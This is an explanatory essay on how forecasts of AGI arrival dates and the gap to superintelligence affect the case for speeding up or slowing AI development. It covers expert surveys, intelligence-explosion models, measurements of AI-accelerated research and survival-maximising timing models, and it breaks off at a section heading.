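# How Forecasts of Transformative AI Bear on Whether to Speed Up or Slow Down

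## Arrival dates, the gap to superintelligence, and the choice of pace

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and of how fast it will improve afterwards. They matter for policy because governments and companies have some control over the pace. A government can tax or subsidise data centres, and a company can start its next training run now or later. Such choices affect, to varying degrees, when AI will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

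Whether the world would be safer if transformative AI arrived a year sooner or a year later depends partly on when it would otherwise arrive and how soon far stronger AI would follow. If arrival is two years away, a year's delay increases the time left to prepare by half, and researchers can spend the extra year on systems fairly close to the ones that worry them. If arrival is twenty years away, the same delay adds only a twentieth, and researchers may not yet know what kind of system they are preparing for. If far stronger AI follows within months, there is little time to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a gap of fifteen years leaves much more.

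AI researchers split almost evenly when asked about the speed of AI progress in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey conducted in October 2023, asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current speed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI professionals, found little consensus on when to build human-level AI, though the few safety researchers in it mostly answered "eventually, but not soon". These answers are hard to interpret without the respondents' forecasts, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can choose the same answer for different reasons.

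### The terms

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies the AI's effects but not its abilities. AI that only generated and tested scientific hypotheses could qualify if it sped up technological progress enough, and so could AI that made mass surveillance cheap, even if neither could do most of what an office worker does.

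Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, but other definitions are in use. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), requires performance at or above human level in most economically valuable work. The forecast date depends heavily on the definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the 2023 survey the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time an economy needs to adopt what is already possible, but two forecasters who seem to disagree by decades may be forecasting different things.

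Superintelligence lies further along the same scale. The standard definition, which Karnofsky cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is any intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

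The arrival date, or timeline, is when AGI first becomes available; "short timelines" means AGI arrives within a few years. The gap, or takeoff, is the time from AGI to superintelligence, which is short in a fast takeoff and long in a slow one. People who expect a short gap usually do so because they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next.

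### Why the date and the gap are separate beliefs

The date by which someone expects AGI is a poor guide to how worried they are. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra observes that even people who doubt the risk of catastrophe now often expect AGI within ten years. Cotra suspects that they differ from worried people in how long they expect the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be.

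To show this, the essay fixes the date at 2028, when it supposes AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same feedback also requires machines to take over the physical side of AI production, such as chipmaking, so the change takes years. Many sceptics think automated research will only speed up progress modestly or keep it from stalling.

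These people could agree on a 2028 arrival date and still want opposite policies. A rival's six-month lead is much more frightening if it amounts to centuries of weapons development than if it amounts to six months of it. Cotra supports slowing down if doing so gives people a year or two to absorb one century's worth of technology before the next century's worth arrives. Someone who doesn't expect progress to be that compressed has less reason to slow down.

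The arrival date of AGI and the length of the gap to superintelligence are separate questions, but their answers are related. Cotra notes that anyone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later arrival, since whatever holds AI back after AGI tends to hold it back before. The definition of AGI also affects both answers. People who expect AGI in a year or two often mean a milder sort of AGI, and a lower bar produces an earlier date and a longer gap even when forecasters agree about what will happen. It therefore helps to ask forecasters for the date of superintelligence too, because that date doesn't depend on how they define AGI.

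### Four cases

Combining a near or far arrival with a short or long gap gives four cases. The dates below are counted from December 2026. They are illustrative, spaced far enough apart to make the differences clear, and they assume nobody deliberately changes the pace.

| | Short gap (1 year) | Long gap (15 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Near arrival (2 years) | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2029 | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2043 |
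| Far arrival (20 years) | AGI in 2046, superintelligence in 2047 | AGI in 2046, superintelligence in 2061 |

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used the same two-by-two matrix of timelines and takeoff speeds, and preferred short timelines with a slow takeoff.

The four cases are not equally likely, but some people expect each of them, and forecasts in late 2026 range from about a year to several decades. With near arrival and a long gap, superintelligence comes after 17 years, and people live and work with AGI for 15 of them. With far arrival and a short gap, it comes after 21 years, and people have AGI for only one of them. A forecast of superintelligence alone would make these two cases look almost identical, even though they offer very different opportunities for testing, regulation and repair.

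An extra year is also a larger proportional increase when the period it extends is short. Added before AGI, it lengthens the run-up by 50 percent if AGI is two years away and by 5 percent if it is 20 years away. Added between AGI and superintelligence, it doubles a one-year gap but lengthens a 14-year gap by only about 7 percent. Whether the proportion or the year itself matters depends on what people do with the time.

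For an individual, the total wait is what matters. Someone who is 60 today would be 63 when superintelligence arrives in the earliest case, 77 or 81 in the two middle cases, and 95 in the latest.

### What speeding up and slowing down can mean

The 2023 survey told respondents to assume that any change of speed affected all projects equally, but real changes seldom do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay at one leading AI developer, whose competitors remained free to carry on. Even so, one developer's pace affects the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

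How long a slowdown can last depends partly on who imposes it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes three arrangements. A frontrunner can use its lead to pause for extra safety work until a competitor catches up. A government can impose a national moratorium, or states can agree on an international prohibition. These last two arrangements can hold for longer, but they are also more likely to outlast their purpose.

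Research and deployment can also move at different speeds. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Several of the rules Gan analyses come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One stops all improvement of frontier models and gives the whole computing budget to customers, so research halts while use grows. Another requires capability researchers to work with models that are nine months old but places no limit on what customers use. A company can also do the reverse, training stronger models and keeping them in-house. In its 2023 text, OpenAI argued against holding systems back in this way, saying that people and institutions adjust better to gradual releases than to a sudden one. A reader who accepted that argument could consistently want faster deployment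 and slower research.

Then there is the question of when. Bostrom splits the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that point:

T = T_agi + T_pause

Here T is the time until launch, the moment when a developer deploys AGI or superintelligence at full scale. People choose how long to pause, but technology determines much of the gap, which is the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected that nobody can just choose a slow takeoff. Bostrom doesn't define AGI and superintelligence exactly, and he grants that deployment may be a continuous process with no single moment of launch. Treating the launch of either one as a single moment seems reasonable if the gap is a year, but less so if it is fifteen years, because AGI would then have been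 in wide use long before superintelligence existed.

These distinctions make sense of positions that sound contradictory. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means hurrying towards AGI and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but makes sense now that they are stronger. Amodei still opposes a pause, which would stop frontier development for a time, and asks instead for pacing, which would limit its speed. So neither Bostrom nor Amodei is well described as an "accelerationist" or a "pauser."

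### Two yardsticks and two kinds of risk

"Safer" usually means one of two things: a better chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe such as extinction, or a better chance that a person alive today lives a long life. The first roughly matches the impersonal view in ethics, on which everyone who might exist in the future counts. The second roughly matches the person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count.

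Extinction is a disaster by both measures, but they weigh ordinary deaths differently. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. These deaths barely affect humanity's chance of survival, but on the person-affecting view they are a large part of what is at stake. Conversely, if people permanently lost control of the world to AI but went on living, humanity would have suffered a catastrophe that many individuals survived.

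According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, faster progress in computer hardware looks bad on balance from the impersonal perspective, but the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

By either measure, delay trades background risk against launch risk. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that continues until launch, and launch risk is the probability that launch itself causes a catastrophe. This applies an older distinction, also Bostrom's, between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows the longer a state lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids: the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that one hits. A step risk comes with the change to a new state, and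 spreading that change over more years does not in itself make the risk larger or smaller.

The arithmetic differs accordingly. If the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, the hazard, is h, the probability of at least one catastrophe over a time t is

1 − e^(−ht)

so that, in Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. Launch risk has no such clock. It falls only if someone uses the time to lower it, and the rate of safety progress is the fraction by which a year of further work does so. At a rate of 10 percent, a launch risk of 20 percent drops to 18 percent after a year. At a rate of zero it stays at 20 percent however long the wait.

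The background risk to humanity includes nuclear war, pandemics and the misuse of existing AI. The background risk to an individual is far larger because it also includes cancer, heart disease and old age. Gan adds that after AGI, a powerful model already in use is itself a source of state risk, so a pause at that stage removes the danger of taking the next step but not the danger from the current system.

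Five mechanisms connect the pace of development to these risks:

- For as long as superintelligence is absent, humanity faces other dangers that it might have helped to prevent.
- People now alive go on dying during a delay, including some whom a successful launch would have saved.
- A year gained while researchers have AGI in front of them may lower launch risk by more, or by less, than a year gained beforehand.
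- Unused computing power and know-how can build up while developers hold back, and this overhang could later make capabilities jump.
- Rivals can use the time to catch up with whoever slows down, and they may take less care.

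## Current forecasts of the arrival date and of the gap

How much each of these mechanisms matters depends on the arrival date and the gap, and forecasters disagree about both. In late 2026, estimates of when AI will match human experts in every field run from 2027 to about 2050. Estimates of the gap are less reliable, because they rest on a model of AI research that nobody has been able to test at the stage where it matters.

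### When AGI might arrive

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply forward on 10 November. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events).

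Two founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, also expect AGI soon. Digg reported Legg's estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait and gave figures in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

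| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028 |
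| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, by way of an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
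| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

The AI Futures Project's figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The panel's medians assume that the milestone arrives this century.

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. Legg and Hassabis presumably see much the same models at work, but Legg is forecasting AI that can do roughly what an ordinary person can, while Hassabis means AI that can do everything the human mind has been shown to do. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. Hardly anyone alive could pass that test, so it makes sense that his date is a year or two later than Legg's.

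Most of the twenty-year difference between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, because their definitions don't explain it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts at virtually everything, whereas the panel's milestone requires only 90th-percentile performance in each profession, yet the panel gives the later date. The panel's milestone is somewhat harder than that percentile suggests, since it covers every profession and a single one where AI lags is enough to delay it.

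Some of it may also reflect when people answered. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason they updated was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out five months after the panel's results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

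They have since kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that don't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures give a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, or somewhat later if they must also show a slower pace in May 2026. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These results are not fully independent, because several rely on data from a single company, Anthropic, or on the METR estimate itself, and all of them would be wrong if the past year's fast progress turned out to be temporary.

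The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in August, and the large revision came in November.

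Recent track records favour the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This is a good reason to discount the panel's medians somewhat, but a weaker reason to believe in 2027, because people who were right about the next 18 months of benchmarks haven't yet shown that they can predict when AI will do everything.

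Opinion shifted in November. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, though many sceptics remain.

### How forecasters estimate the gap

Most arguments for a short gap rely on an intelligence explosion, which depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. Once AI takes over AI research, a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher instead of relying on people. This larger research effort finds better algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones, so the effort grows again. But researchers also use up the easy improvements, and each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty, and otherwise fades.

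A single number, usually written r, captures the balance. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort to date. Then

S ∝ R^r

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort that goes in each month is proportional to S. To double S, the total R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the monthly effort has also doubled since the last time. Each doubling therefore takes

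2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. When r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate, and when r is less than 1 they come more and more slowly.

Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over research lasts four months. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about ten doublings:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
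|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |

Over a limited number of doublings, nothing dramatic happens at r = 1, though people often treat it as the line between an explosion and no explosion. The total time for a thousandfold gain falls smoothly from about eight years at r = 0.8 to about two years at r = 1.2. The starting speed matters just as much. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, every total would shrink to a quarter, and even at r = 0.8 the thousandfold gain would take only about two years. The gap also depends on how many doublings lie between AGI and superintelligence, which nobody knows.

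The research organisation Forethought published two papers in 2025 that try to estimate these numbers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether better software alone, with no extra chips, could produce runaway progress. They look at how quickly research effort has improved algorithms in the past and conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also think developers might find ways around two obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms takes a lot of computing power.

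Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, go on to estimate the size of the effect. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research, and it holds the stock of chips fixed. They assume that:

- r starts somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, and falls as software nears its limits;
- full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it has been;
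- software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches those limits.

On these assumptions, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress will.

The implied gap depends on how far superintelligence lies beyond AGI. Someone who thinks it is three years of progress beyond AGI at the recent pace can read the 60 percent as support for a gap of a year or less. For someone who thinks it is ten years of progress beyond, the figure is 20 percent. The assumed range for r runs from strongly fading progress to a violent explosion, and choosing that range takes a lot of judgement. The probabilities are best read as a careful statement of uncertainty by people who take the explosion seriously.

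An older estimate, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), still circulates in these discussions. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. The model included growing investment in chips as well as better algorithms. But those three years end roughly where the gap begins, because AI that can do 100 percent of intellectual work is already AGI.

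The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* used a different method. It divides the path to superintelligence into stages, estimates how long people would need to complete each stage without AI's help, and divides that time by the speed-up that AI provides. A reader defending the scenario on the newsletter Interconnects guessed that people without AI's help would need perhaps five years to get from AI that fully automates research engineering to AI that automates all of AI research. If the engineering AI makes research five times as fast, that stage takes one year. The next stage starts with more capable AI, so research goes faster still.

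In *AI 2027*, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and calculated that at this rate the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75 percent. Since this period also starts before AGI, the gap from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter than the year and a half between those dates.

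The November update adds a toy model by Davidson that gives about a year until superintelligence, assuming that software progress alone is enough for runaway growth. Someone who doubts that r is high enough, or thinks that chips will limit progress, has no reason to accept the one-year figure.

### What measurements of AI-assisted research show

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects that the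 fourfold figure is somewhat too high as well.

Claude's progress is clearest on tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The absolute numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison between models is fair.

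Skill at choosing what to do next is harder to measure, and there is less evidence about it. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude can often suggest a better next step when a researcher has gone off course, but it does not yet choose better than a researcher who is doing well.

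More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Kwa, a METR researcher writing about the eightfold figure, considers a case in which coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the output of code, so an eightfold rise means that the proportions have changed. Researchers may be replacing other work with code, or writing code that is worth less. One commenter reported an example of the second, saying their team tests product ideas faster than before but finds good ones about as often.

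OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same title, subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring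 training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR's assessment comes closest to measuring the speed of progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. (Eighty percent of a 90 percent gain is 72 percent, which fits the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues use.)

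Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. When METR includes other developers' models, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. But Anthropic's view is close to METR's. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly denied a doubling in August, while a private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two.

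Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that its index of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One new training method, invented by people, more than doubled the rate. That is why METR's 80 percent figure, which METR calls substantially uncertain, matters so much to the forecasts.

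Even if all these numbers are right, they provide little evidence about the gap. They come from a period in which people still choose the research directions and companies keep adding chips, whereas the model of the gap covers a later period in which AI does everything and the supply of chips may be nearly fixed. A measured speed-up of 1.7 times helps researchers estimate the starting speed and makes an early arrival more likely. It doesn't reveal r, because a pace that has doubled once could double again in six months or stay where it is for years. To estimate r, a researcher would need to know how much software improves for each unit of research effort, with computing power held constant. Anthropic may have some of this evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

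### Why the gap could be long

A long gap doesn't require AI to stop improving. It requires only that progress depend on something that more AI researchers can't supply quickly, and the most obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a developer that doubles its number of AI researchers doesn't thereby double its chips. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce on the same chips raises useful research effort by a factor of 2^a, where a is less than 1. The condition for accelerating progress then becomes

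a × r > 1

With a = 0.6, twice as many AI researchers get only about 1.5 times as much done. This lowers r from 1.2, which gave an explosion earlier, to 0.72, and each doubling takes about 18 percent longer than the last. The value of a is probably the most important disagreement about the gap. People who expect a short gap reply that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute, and that AI researchers would choose experiments more carefully. Both effects push a back towards 1.

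eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August as researchers used agents more. But available computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

Chips, in turn, depend on factories and electricity. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and bandwidth between chips among the possible limits on progress, along with the possibility that scaling up current methods can't produce good research judgement. It thinks a stall is unlikely, because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. Chip supply could still slow progress later, once companies have found the easy gains and need many more chips. The slow view in Cotra's essay is based on this constraint.

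Human steps can hold research back too. Anthropic has found that its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 percent of research work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that 80 percent instantly, research goes only five times as fast. Thirty years of research at today's pace would then take six years, which is much quicker, though nothing like an explosion. But that limit holds only while people or equipment still do the remaining 20 percent, and AI companies are working hard to shrink that share.

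Data could be another limit. AI can practise coding and mathematics on its own because a computer can check the answers, but learning whether a research programme was a good idea may mean waiting months for results. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how well this evidence applies to more complex work. Skills that AI can only learn slowly could therefore delay superintelligence even after AI has advanced rapidly in programming.

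METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an imminent stall in progress and makes the early dates for automated research more plausible. It is much weaker evidence about the second or fifth year after AGI, when AI would have used up any remaining slack in the existing stock of chips.

Physical and social processes will slow the effects of superintelligence more than its arrival. As Anthropic puts it, more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", and it can't bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. Someone could therefore expect superintelligence within a year of AGI and still expect patients to wait much longer for treatments that doctors know to be safe.

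## When delay raises humanity's chance of survival

A year's delay postpones everything good that superintelligence might do, and on the impersonal view that loss looks enormous. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates its size. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

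The essay nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might shift the date by years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses one billionth of its value, and 10 million years make up 1 percent.

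This assumes that more good lives are better, roughly in proportion to their number, and that a life doesn't matter less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. Existential risk here also covers anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become, so never developing the technology could be a catastrophe too.

None of this establishes that delay lowers the risk. Background risk continues while people wait, and even 0.1 percent a year is a million times as large as the billionth lost through delay itself. On the impersonal view, nearly the whole case for speed rests on this background risk.

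### The basic timing model

Bostrom, in the 2026 paper on timing, credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off. Humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. Let s be the yearly background risk of extinction, p0 the launch risk if launch happened at once, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. After a wait of t years, launch risk is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt)

and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

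e^(−st) · (1 − p(t))

A little more waiting lowers the first factor at the proportional rate s. It raises the second at the proportional rate r·p/(1 − p), because the chance of a safe launch is 1 − p and it grows by r·p a year. Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and the two are equal when

p = s / (r + s)

Launch risk reaches that level after

t = (1/r) · ln(p0 · (r + s) / s)

years, provided it starts above it. If it starts below, the best time to launch is immediately.

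Suppose launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, which makes r about 0.105, and background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The stopping level is then 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9 percent, which launch risk reaches after 29 years. Waiting until then raises humanity's chance of survival to 96.2 percent, from 80 percent with an immediate launch.

Most of that gain comes early. Waiting ten years raises the chance of survival to 92.1 percent, and waiting 20 raises it to 95.6 percent. Extending the wait from 20 years to 29 adds less than one point, and extending it from 29 to 40 loses less than half a point. So choosing between a decade's wait and none matters much more than waiting exactly 29 years.

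The result depends heavily on the other two inputs. The table keeps the initial launch risk at 20 percent and shows the best wait, with the resulting chance of survival in brackets.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years (99%) | 4 years (95%) |
| 10% | 29 years (96%) | 8 years (84%) |
| 5% | 46 years (94%) | 4 years (80%) |
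| 2% | 72 years (89%) | No wait (80%) |
| 1% | 79 years (84%) | No wait (80%) |

As safety progress slows, the best wait before launch grows longer and then falls to zero. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, the best wait peaks at about 80 years, when launch risk falls by a little over 1 percent a year. If launch risk falls by less than 0.4 percent a year, progress is too slow for waiting to help, and the best wait is zero. Bostrom finds the same pattern when the aim is to lengthen individual lives.

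The condition for waiting at all is easier to use than the length of the wait, because it asks for less. A first year of delay helps if

r > s · (1 − p0) / p0

If the launch risk is 20 percent, safety progress has to be at least four times the background risk for delay to raise humanity's chance of survival. If the launch risk is 5 percent, it has to be at least nineteen times the background risk. Someone who thinks launch is fairly safe therefore needs much better evidence that extra research helps before they should favor a delay.

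Two groups would rationally use a higher s than humanity's own. Discounting future lives by 1 percent a year has the same effect in the formula as a 1 percent background risk, so the right-hand column applies to anyone who does this. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would, if it cared only about itself, launch once the risk from launching fell below about 9 percent. For humanity as a whole, with s at 0.1 percent, the threshold is ten times lower.

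### What the forecasts change

A near arrival date and a short gap both raise launch risk because they leave less time to prepare and to learn from weaker systems, though neither the date nor the gap appears in the formula.

Suppose, as before, that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20 percent risk, and that safety work lowers this risk by 10 percent a year whatever AI exists at the time. The best launch date is then the end of 2055 in all four cases. The forecast only determines how much of the wait has to be deliberate.

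| Case | Superintelligence by default | Launch risk then | Survival if launched then | Best change to the date | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near arrival, short gap | 2029 | 14.6% | 85.2% | Delay 26 years | 11 points |
| Near arrival, long gap | 2043 | 3.3% | 95.0% | Delay 12 years | 1.2 points |
| Far arrival, short gap | 2047 | 2.2% | 95.8% | Delay 8 years | 0.4 points |
| Far arrival, long gap | 2061 | 0.5% | 96.1% | Speed up by 6 years | 0.1 points |

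On these assumptions, delay matters a lot only when arrival is near and the gap is short. In other cases, most of the useful waiting would happen by default. Two people with different forecasts could therefore agree about every risk in the model, yet one could want a decades-long halt while the other thought the question hardly mattered.

The table probably understates the risk, and therefore the benefit of delay, when AGI is far off, because it assumes that research done before AGI exists is as useful as research on AGI itself. If work before AGI lowered the risk by only 3 percent a year, a launch in 2047 would still carry a risk of almost 10 percent, and the best delay would add about 6.5 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 0.4.

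Other growing dangers shorten the wait. If background risk starts at 0.1 percent but rises by 5 percent a year, perhaps because engineered pathogens become easier to make, the wait falls from 29 years to about 20. Only dangers that a successful launch would remove count here, because a risk that would be just as large afterwards gives no reason to hurry.

### Growth as a way out of danger

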